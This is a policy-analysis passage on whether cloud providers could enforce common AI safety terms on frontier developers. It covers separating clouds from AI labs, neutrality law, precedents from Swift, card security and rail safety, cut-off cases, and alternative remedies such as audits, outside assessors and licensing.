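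A frontier developer couldn't quickly move all its computing. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and few places have that much power to spare. A single training run is easier to move. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes about 1,450 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and related equipment. At that rate, the 38,000 chips in the example would need about 55 megawatts before cooling, which many countries could supply. The developer's staff could use the chips remotely without moving.

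Some governments might welcome the business. Heim and colleagues compare them to Ireland, which attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. They note that a government sceptical of AI risks would see little harm in lax rules. They also acknowledge that nobody has established how readily developers and clouds would move, so the size of the threat is uncertain.

One proposed remedy is a club of countries that share oversight standards and restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that don't. The United States and its allies control much of the supply chain for these chips, and the remote access rule of November 2026 already relies on that position to influence foreign data centres. However, a club could harm American chip makers, and it would lose its power if a country outside it learned to make comparable chips.

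### Building instead of renting

A developer that owns its data centres does not have to accept a cloud provider's terms. Ramzanali, whose bill excludes self-built compute, concedes that such a developer would remain vertically integrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) helps estimate the size of this gap. It covers the compute that five American developers used for research, training and running their models in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents.

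| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent, SpaceX |

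The three developers inside larger companies used about 3.19 million of the 6.13 million chips, or 52%. The largest uncertainty is how many of its chips Google gives to DeepMind. Across the interval for DeepMind's figure, the three developers' share ranges from 47% to 59%.

How much of this 52% would escape the safety terms depends on the law. Meta doesn't need a cloud business to train its models, so its 16% would almost certainly fall outside a law that covered only clouds. Google and SpaceX also rent chips to others, so a separation law would apply to them. But if they could sell only the rental business and keep the data centres that their own labs use, the whole 52% would escape. If the law made them sell those data centres too, their labs would become ordinary cloud customers, at least until they built new data centres.

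These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has also signed deals to rent compute, which makes 52% slightly too high. The estimate for Anthropic relies heavily on a leaked memo in which OpenAI described its competitor. The totals probably also leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Adding Epoch AI's upper estimate for those chips, about a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, would lower the self-built share to 49%.

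The rented share of compute has probably changed since then and could move in either direction. In 2026 SpaceX leased a large part of its capacity to Anthropic, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Both increase the rented share. But OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning more of their compute, and strict terms at every cloud would give them another reason to buy it.

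Heim and colleagues compare developers that supply their own computing power to corporations that run their own banks, and suggest that a regulator inspect them directly. Ansari reviews another possibility, a meter inside each chip that counts operations in any data centre, whoever owns it. Such a meter would also help against splitting and relocation, but no working prototype exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips are in use.

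### Swift's security programme

Owners of shared networks have sometimes imposed the same security terms on thousands of users. Swift is a cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks. In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its Swift connection to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They exploited a weakness in the customer's own system and got away with $81 million.

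Swift responded with a Customer Security Programme and wrote the controls itself. The 2019 version had 19 mandatory and 10 advisory controls. By 2026 there were 26 mandatory and 6 advisory, according to Deloitte's *Swift CSP compliance*.

Swift's *Attest to increase community transparency* explains that every user must declare each year whether it meets the controls, and that new users must do so before they connect. Since 2021, users have also had to submit an independent assessment. The Payments Association's *Staying apace with Swift's Customer Security Programme* describes a further check, in which assessors paid by Swift arrive without warning.

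Swift's published sanction is mild. Swift reserves the right to report a user to the user's financial supervisor if the user hasn't declared full compliance. Users also face pressure from other banks. A bank that admits to missing a control appears as non-compliant in Swift's database, though according to Swift's *Customer Security Programme*, only banks with permission can see the record. If those banks find its security poor, they can treat its payment orders with more suspicion.

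| Year | Share of customers that submitted a declaration | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89% | Their level of compliance, whether or not they met every control |
| 2019 | 91% | Compliance with the 2019 controls |
| 2021 | 89% | Compliance, with an independent assessment from over 94% of those declaring |

Swift published these figures about its own programme. In each year, the customers that made declarations accounted for over 99% of its traffic. Euromoney's *Swift customers step up to standards* notes that the 2017 deadline required banks only to report their status, so the first figure is weak evidence of security. The 2021 figure is better evidence because it implies that about 84% of all customers had submitted an independent assessment, although a submitted assessment doesn't prove that the controls worked.

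The remaining customers sent less than 1% of the messages, but traffic is a poor measure of risk, since Bangladesh Bank was just one customer among thousands. Thefts continued after the first deadline. In 2018 thieves sent false payment orders worth about $2 million from City Union Bank in India and took about $10 million from Banco de Chile. The thefts alone don't show whether either bank had met the controls or whether the controls were too weak.

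### The payment card standard

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB are competitors, but in December 2004 they replaced their separate security programmes with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which covers everyone who handles card data. In 2006 they set up a joint council to maintain it. The standard's twelve main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and regularly testing security systems.

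The largest merchants need a yearly on-site assessment, usually by an outside assessor that the council has approved. Smaller merchants mostly fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Merchants generally hire and pay their own assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

The card companies enforce the standard through the bank that processes a merchant's card payments. They can fine the bank, whose contract with the merchant usually lets it recover the money. In serious cases, the merchant can lose the right to accept cards. After thieves stole card data from the retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected about $13 million from Genesco's two banks, which passed the cost on to Genesco. Genesco disputed the charges in court.

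Measured compliance is much lower than the share of banks making declarations to Swift. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that 55% met every requirement at an interim check in 2016. The figure fell to 28% in 2019 and recovered to 43% in 2020. Most of these companies had passed a full assessment before, so many had let their security slip since then. A developer could do the same after showing a cloud its yearly audit.

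Some companies that passed their assessments still lost data. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, had a valid assessment when thieves stole details of around 130 million cards in 2008. Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers. After the Heartland theft, Visa said that no company had been fully compliant at the moment of its breach. That may have been true, but it makes the standard hard to judge, because every breach then counts as a failure to follow the standard.

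### Neutrality or lack of an exit

Both standards came from networks whose owners had a stake in the users. Banks own Swift, and in 2004 they also owned Visa and Mastercard. American Express ran a network and issued its own cards. Structural separation therefore can't explain why these organisations imposed common terms.

The lack of alternatives is a better explanation. A bank that makes international payments has no close substitute for Swift, and a large retailer can rarely do without Visa or Mastercard. Users might have avoided the terms if a comparable network had offered easier ones. A different kind of neutrality may still have helped. Thousands of institutions share ownership of Swift, so no single bank could expect to design the controls to hurt its rivals. Two cases aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributed, particularly since both networks also had a strong interest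 in preventing fraud.

Clouds have less power over their users than Swift has, because a developer can rent from several of them or build its own data centres. They are more like the banks that process card payments. Those banks could win merchants from each other by ignoring merchants' poor security, but the card companies can fine any of them, and no large merchant can do without the cards. To keep the same terms, competing clouds would need a similar enforcer, such as a regulator or a supplier of chips that every cloud has to buy.

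## The law a separated compute layer would need

A regulator that wanted every cloud to enforce the same safety terms would need a law that lets clouds turn customers away. Supporters of separation mostly want to stop clouds from doing that. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), two law professors who propose applying utility law to AI companies, describe computing capacity as a commodity that should be open to all kinds of uses, like electricity. Under a duty to serve, a cloud would have to accept every customer who met its published, reasonable terms. It could no longer shut out a developer for competitive reasons, but it might have to rent chips to one it considered reckless.

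American railroads have faced this conflict over dangerous cargo. In 2009 Union Pacific asked its federal regulator, the Surface Transportation Board, to excuse it from quoting prices for shipments of chlorine, a poisonous gas, from Utah to Texas and Louisiana. The railroad argued that the risk was unnecessary because buyers could get chlorine from closer suppliers. The board refused because a railroad's duty to serve extends to hazardous cargo that meets federal safety rules. A cloud provider with the same duty could turn away a developer only for breaking an official safety rule, and no such rule yet governs access to compute.

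Narechania and Sitaraman say that platforms with such a duty must generally be open to all comers "with limited exceptions". They also suggest making cloud providers liable for what their customers do, or licensing everyone who uses a cloud, so that providers would screen out bad actors. They concede that screening could make it harder for new companies to enter the market. A law that combined these ideas would have to specify which refusals count as screening and which as discrimination.

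### What the separation clause covers

Under Ramzanali's sample bill, a cloud could not "own, control, or have a beneficial interest in" a business that develops, sells or uses AI models or applications. Google would clearly have to give up either its cloud or DeepMind, but the bill is less clear about minority stakes. Clouds would have 12 months to separate from their AI businesses. AT&T took almost two years to complete its break-up after agreeing to it in January 1982.

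It defines control mainly as holding at least 25% of a company's stock, profits, assets or board seats. The biggest minority stakes, including Microsoft's in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic, fall just short of that. Amazon's would still fall short if it converted all its notes. Under a separate test, borrowed from the rules on foreign investment, an investor below 25% could still have control if it can in practice direct important decisions.

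The bill defines a "beneficial interest" as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. The consultation rights that FTC staff found in some partnerships might qualify. Amazon could perhaps keep its non-voting shares in Anthropic by giving up any access to the company's plans. But the bill doesn't define "owning" a business, and a court could decide that holding shares counts.

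These definitions work well for the problems that worry Ramzanali, such as copied products and favouritism in who gets chips, because both depend on information or influence. They work less well for leniency on safety, because a cloud provider with no influence over a lab can still have a financial reason to enforce safety terms on it less strictly. The bill would have to ban every kind of financial interest to remove that motive.

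The bill also treats anyone with a beneficial interest in a cloud provider as a cloud provider. If OpenAI's shares in CoreWeave gave it access to CoreWeave's confidential plans, OpenAI could count as a cloud provider and would have to stop making models or give up that access.

Separation on these terms would also take away clouds' best way to see how models are used. The bill bars a cloud from selling AI models, so Anthropic or another company would have to take over the services through which Amazon, Google and Microsoft now sell Claude. Those clouds would then no longer handle users' requests to the model. A cloud could still use AI to improve its own operations, which probably includes running a classifier to detect training runs.

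The bill's ban on shared staff also covers contractors. Read literally, it would stop a security assessor from working for a cloud provider and one of its developer customers at the same time, so a law that relied on outside assessors would need an exception for them.

### Whether a cloud could lawfully refuse an unsafe developer

The neutrality clause bars a cloud provider from discriminating among "similarly situated" users in access, price or quality of service. Ramzanali's summary limits this protection to lawful and reasonable uses, but the draft text omits those words and has no exception for safety.

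Suppose two developers each want 50,000 chips for a year. One supplies an outside evaluation of its last model and the other won't, so the cloud rents only to the first. Turning the second away would be illegal if a court compared only their orders, because the developers would then be similarly situated. They wouldn't be if the court also considered whether each had met a condition the cloud published in advance, and the cloud's decision would be legal.

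The second reading is better. The bill requires clouds to publish their "policies related to denial of service", which would make little sense if every denial were illegal. Ramzanali also explains that neutrality rules can include both a duty to serve all comers and a ban on unequal treatment, and the bill includes only the ban. A cloud could therefore probably require the same document from every large developer. It would have a much weaker legal case for refusing one developer because the cloud's staff thought that company careless.

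Even a cloud with a good case might hesitate to refuse a developer, because anyone injured by a violation could sue for three times the loss plus legal costs. If a refusal cost a developer $200 million, the cloud would risk $600 million. With a 10% chance of losing in court, the expected cost would be $60 million before legal fees. The bill has no comparable penalty for accepting a dangerous customer. However, a developer that had met the terms could sue if it lost business because the cloud excused a competitor from them. Such a lawsuit could force the cloud to hand over internal records, one of the few ways an outsider might discover a waiver.

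Another provision stops a cloud from using non-public information about customers' usage to make business decisions, except to provide or improve its cloud services. It targets companies that copy their customers' products. But a developer might argue that it also stops the cloud from using power readings or chip counts to enforce a safety term, or from sharing them with other clouds to detect a training run split across them.

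The bill's customer checks don't provide a safety ground either. The bill would revive, within 90 days, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign customers, but without the duty to report the training of large models. Ramzanali notes that civil society groups had called that duty impractical and unsupported by proven risks.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a later proposal for AI models, contains some of the missing exceptions. It would forbid model developers only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination among the businesses that build on their models. A developer wouldn't have to serve companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on federal sanctions or national security lists. Another clause is evidently meant to let developers protect against malicious or illegal activity and security incidents, but a grammatical error makes it mean that nothing requires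 them to do so.

If Congress copied those exceptions into the cloud bill, a cloud could refuse a hacker or a sanctioned company. It still might not be able to refuse a law-abiding developer that hadn't tested its model, because failing to test isn't malicious, usually isn't illegal and isn't a security incident. The law would need more specific wording, along these lines:

- A developer that lacks a document required of everyone at its scale is not similarly situated to one that has it.
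- The cloud must publish the requirement in advance and apply it to any business in which it has a financial interest.
- The cloud may use measurements of a customer's hardware to check compliance, but not to compete with the customer.
- A cloud that applies a regulator's requirement in good faith doesn't owe triple damages if it makes a mistake.

A separate statute could require clouds to refuse developers without an evaluation. It would take effect alongside the neutrality clause in Ramzanali's bill, because the bill provides that nothing in it limits the application of any other law.

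### Who should write the terms

Heim and colleagues point out that clouds can go beyond government rules by adding conditions on AI development to their own terms of service. This is quick and needs no new law, but the terms would differ from cloud to cloud, and developers could choose the cloud with the least strict terms. An integrated cloud could also word a condition so that it didn't apply to its own lab, as Apple did when it defined "tracking" in a way that left out its own practices.

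A joint industry body, like the council that maintains the payment card standard, would produce one set of terms. In the United States it would risk an antitrust case, because an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone may be an illegal boycott. The Supreme Court considered a very similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave its seal to those it judged safe and durable. A manufacturer complained that the association had twice refused its burner without using objective tests, that competing manufacturers had influenced the decisions, and that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for burners without the seal. The court held that these allegations, if true, described an antitrust violation. A cloud association that certified AI developers would face the same complaint from developers it rejected.

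Fair procedures reduce the antitrust risk but don't remove it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer. It gave him no notice, reasons or hearing, and the Supreme Court held it liable under antitrust law. In 1985 the court added that the lack of a hearing doesn't by itself make an exclusion illegal, and that much depends on whether the group controls something competitors need. Three cloud providers with two thirds of the market might well have that control. They would be safer if the joint body only published a standard and certified developers, and each provider decided independently whether to require the certificate. But then providers could again compete for developers by dropping the requirement.

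If a regulator writes the terms, clouds can apply them because the law requires it, without having to agree among themselves. The regulator can also set terms for compute that a company keeps for its own use. But a regulator is slow and, at least at first, lacks technical knowledge. The electricity industry addresses this by dividing the work between industry and government. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made reliability standards mandatory. An industry-funded body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, drafts the standards, and a federal commission approves them or sends them back. Power companies that break them can face heavy fines. Under a similar arrangement for compute, engineers from clouds and labs would write the tests, and a public body would decide whether the tests were strict enough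 and fair to competitors.

### When a track owner approved the train operators

Someone must also decide whether a developer has met the terms. On Britain's railways, the infrastructure owner made that decision about train operators. When the government broke up the national railway in 1994, a new company called Railtrack took over the track, signals and stations, while others ran the trains. Railtrack was therefore similar to a cloud provider without its own AI lab. It also had something like a duty to serve, because the economic regulator could order it to give an operator access to the track.

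Every train operator had to write a safety case, a document that set out the risks of its business and how it controlled them, for example by training drivers. Railtrack had to accept the operator's safety case before its trains could run. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a government agency, accepted Railtrack's own safety case.

On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains service leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an express almost head-on, killing 31 people. The Thames driver, who was among the dead, had qualified about two weeks earlier. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years.

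Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in two parts in 2001. The first part found that the driver's training had been inadequate and that Railtrack had failed to act on repeated warnings about the signal, which was hard to see. It also criticised government inspectors for doing too little. Railtrack had also accepted the safety case of the operator that trained the driver.

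The second part dealt with how the industry managed safety. The obvious objection to Railtrack judging operators' safety cases was that it had commercial reasons to keep traffic moving. It earned its income from those operators and paid them compensation when it delayed their trains. The government had already moved this job to the HSE, which began accepting operators' safety cases on 31 December 2000, and Cullen supported the change. He also recommended giving the job of setting industry standards to a body that Railtrack didn't control, and creating an independent accident investigator. The Rail Safety and Standards Board opened in 2003 and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch in 2005.

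The crash counts against assuming that an infrastructure owner will be a good judge simply because it has no stake in the companies it judges. It doesn't prove that Railtrack approved operators more leniently than the HSE would have, since the HSE's own inspectors had also missed the problem. Later improvements in safety can't be credited to the new arrangement either, because the railways also fitted equipment that automatically stops many trains at red signals. A cloud provider would have the same conflict of interest as Railtrack. If thieves stole a model's weights through a flaw in the provider's network, the provider would be investigating its customer's security when its own was at fault.

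### Cut-offs as a tool of private or state power

A cloud provider with a legal right to refuse developers on safety grounds could use that right for other purposes, and so could a government acting through the provider. Four recent cases show how cut-offs have worked, though none concerned the safety testing of a frontier model.

After rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, with about a day's notice. Amazon said that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler couldn't moderate its users effectively. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach and that Amazon had treated Twitter better. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. The contract also allowed immediate suspension, and the comparison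 with Twitter failed because Amazon wasn't hosting Twitter's feed. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host.

**Microsoft and the Israeli military.** In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September the company disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry but left the ministry's other services running. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings elsewhere by then. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data.

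**Anthropic and Windsurf.** This case took place one level above the cloud, between a model developer and a company that built on its model. Ramzanali and Rajan recount how Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf made a programming tool, and the press had reported that OpenAI was buying it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had a second commercial reason, since it sold its own programming tool. The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose would have made the cut-off illegal.

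**The Pentagon and Anthropic.** In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors and also supply Anthropic's compute. Taken literally, the announcement would have cut off most of the chips Claude ran on. The formal designation in March was narrower, and the cloud providers kept serving Anthropic outside defence work.

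Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures challenged in her court, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled whether the designation was lawful.

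Separating clouds from labs would not have affected Hegseth's threat, which depended on the clouds' military contracts, not their shares in Anthropic. Parts of the proposed laws could strengthen a future threat. If the cloud bill copied the exception for companies that the government has identified as national security risks, a cloud could drop a developer in Anthropic's position without breaking the neutrality rule. Ramzanali would also designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure, partly so that the government could use emergency powers to allocate cloud capacity for defence.

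#### Safeguards

In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), Heim, Anderljung and Belfield acknowledge that control over compute could tempt officials to abuse their power and companies to capture their regulator. They recommend legal limits on the kinds of controls a government can impose and the information it can demand. They also propose procedural protections, including public consultation on rules, inspectors general, whistleblower protection, judicial review and public reports. More speculatively, they suggest that the riskiest training runs might need electronic approval from several parties before starting, much as launching some nuclear weapons requires more than one authorised person.

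Combined with the milder sanctions that Heim and colleagues suggest, such as slowing a customer's access or imposing a fine, these protections could produce a procedure like this:

1. The regulator publishes the grounds for restricting compute, and every large cloud puts them in its contracts.
2. A cloud that suspects a breach sends the developer its evidence and a deadline for responding.
3. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the cloud withholds new capacity but leaves existing services running.
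4. An independent panel hears both sides within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, and can order a partial or full suspension.
5. Either side can appeal to a court, and the panel publishes its decision with trade secrets removed.

In an emergency, the cloud could suspend a developer before the hearing if the panel heard the case within a few days. Amazon might have met the emergency test with Parler, since it feared further violence around the presidential inauguration on 20 January. Anthropic would have had trouble meeting it with Windsurf, because an expected takeover by a competitor isn't a safety ground. The procedure would protect a developer less well from a minister who informally pressured clouds, so the law would also have to forbid officials from demanding a cut-off outside the procedure.

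Two weeks' notice is a long delay if a model is already helping someone attack computer systems, and a determined developer could use that time to copy the model's weights to another cloud, much as Unit 8200 reportedly moved its recordings.

### The objection to customer checks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes broad know-your-customer rules for AI. Its main evidence comes from banks, which must report cash transactions above $10,000. In one year, it says, American bank reporting rules cost $59 billion, produced 28 million reports and led to only 275 investigations by the tax agency, or about $215 million and 100,000 reports per investigation. Other agencies also use the reports, so these figures understate the public benefit, but they do suggest that collecting more information doesn't necessarily catch more criminals.

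The Cato Institute expects the same problems with AI. Companies that face penalties for missing a dangerous customer would report every doubtful case. Dishonest customers would lie or divide their work among accounts and providers. The records would attract hackers, since they might show which companies were looking for weaknesses in which systems. The cost of compliance would also burden start-ups more than the largest companies.

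Its main example is an AI lab that must monitor customers doing cybersecurity work, where a hospital's security tester and a criminal might type identical requests. Checks on who rents frontier-scale compute involve far fewer people. The essay on governing compute by Heim and colleagues would apply them only to direct buyers of large amounts of AI compute. The checks would use information cloud providers already have, such as the type of chips and the hours of use, so ordinary users of an AI model would give up almost no privacy.

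This answers the complaint about volume better than the complaint about evasion, since a company can split a training run across clouds to stay under the threshold, as bank customers do with cash deposits. It also works only while the threshold stays high. As chips improve, a fixed threshold covers ever smaller companies, so Heim and colleagues want the law to require regular reviews. Even the Cato Institute accepts identity checks when a lab gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems, which, like a large lease of chips, involves a small number of known customers and a lot of potential harm.

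### Remedies short of separation

Separation is one of several ways to address the failures described earlier. The table compares the likely effects of each option, assuming a regulator has already set the safety terms.

| Remedy | Leniency toward a cloud's own lab | Excess strictness toward rivals | Fear of losing a large customer | Clouds offering easier terms | Self-built compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
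| Separation | Removes the ownership motive | Removes the ownership motive | No help; may worsen it | No help | No help |
| Rules that cover in-house use | Gives the lab a standard to meet | No help | No help | No help | Covers it |
| Equal-treatment audits | Can find waivers | Can find extra burdens | Can find waivers | No help | No help |
| Internal firewall | Limits pressure from the lab | Limits use of rivals' secrets | No help | No help | No help |
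| Outside assessors | Take over the judgment | Take over the judgment | Take over the judgment, not the loss of rent | Help if every cloud must use them | Help if developers must hire them |
| Licensing of clouds | Makes leniency costly | Makes unfairness costly | Can outweigh the lost rent | Sets a minimum | Helps only if private data centres need a licence |

Ramzanali disputes that separation is expensive, at least for shareholders. A company that sells its cloud receives equal value in return, and investors may value the two businesses more highly apart. An independent cloud could also win customers who don't want to buy from a competitor. But these arguments concern investors, and don't make up for the parent losing its knowledge of its lab or the cloud losing its view of the models it hosts.

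The stronger argument for separation is that it is easy to enforce. Narechania and Sitaraman consider equal-treatment rules second best because a regulator has to study a company's behaviour or wait for customers to complain, which they may be afraid to do. Checking whether a company owns a lab is much simpler. But they add that a separated platform can still choose which customers to serve, so they would keep an equal-treatment rule too. A regulator would then have to do much of the difficult supervision that separation was supposed to avoid.

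Extending the rules to in-house use is probably the easiest improvement to make. It would cover Meta, which separation wouldn't, and would require Google's computing division to ask DeepMind for the same evaluation report it asks of Anthropic. But on its own, it would leave Google to decide whether DeepMind's report was good enough.

An equal-treatment audit would test such decisions. With only a few frontier developers, an auditor couldn't rely on averages. If a cloud approved its own lab's reports in four days and a rival's in nine, the rival's reports might simply have been worse. The auditor could remove the names from all the files, ask specialists what they would have decided, and compare their answers with the cloud's decisions. Reviewing files wouldn't reveal an unwritten waiver, so the audit would also have to include interviews with staff and protection for those who spoke up. A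 firewall between the cloud and the lab would help the auditor by clearly documenting who was supposed to talk to whom.

With outside assessors, the infrastructure owner would no longer also be the judge, as it was under Railtrack and under AT&T's protective device requirement. A cloud with its own AI lab would avoid suspicion of bias, and a cloud without one would avoid arguing with its best customer. There would also be fewer chances to collude, because a cloud and a developer could no longer agree between themselves that a test had gone well. The regulator would have to choose and pay the assessors, for the reasons the Gujarat experiment showed, and a cloud would still have to act on their findings.

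Licensing would give a cloud provider a reason to enforce its safety terms. Heim and colleagues suggest that clouds might need a licence to buy advanced AI chips, much as banks need a charter before they can accept insured deposits. Suppose a regulator suspended a cloud for a month whenever it caught the cloud ignoring a breach. CoreWeave's largest customer brings in about $366 million of its $1,220 million in monthly revenue, so ignoring a month-long breach would save $366 million but risk $1,220 million. Enforcement would be cheaper if the chance of getting caught were above 30%, the customer's share of revenue. In early 2025, that share was 72%, so the chance would have had to be above 72%. Licensing therefore works least well on clouds that depend most on one customer.

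A regulator might also hesitate to suspend a large cloud provider, because hospitals, banks and government offices depend on it. A month without Amazon's cloud could do more harm than the original breach. Blocking new purchases of AI chips would be a more believable threat, since it would slow the provider's growth in AI without disrupting its other customers.
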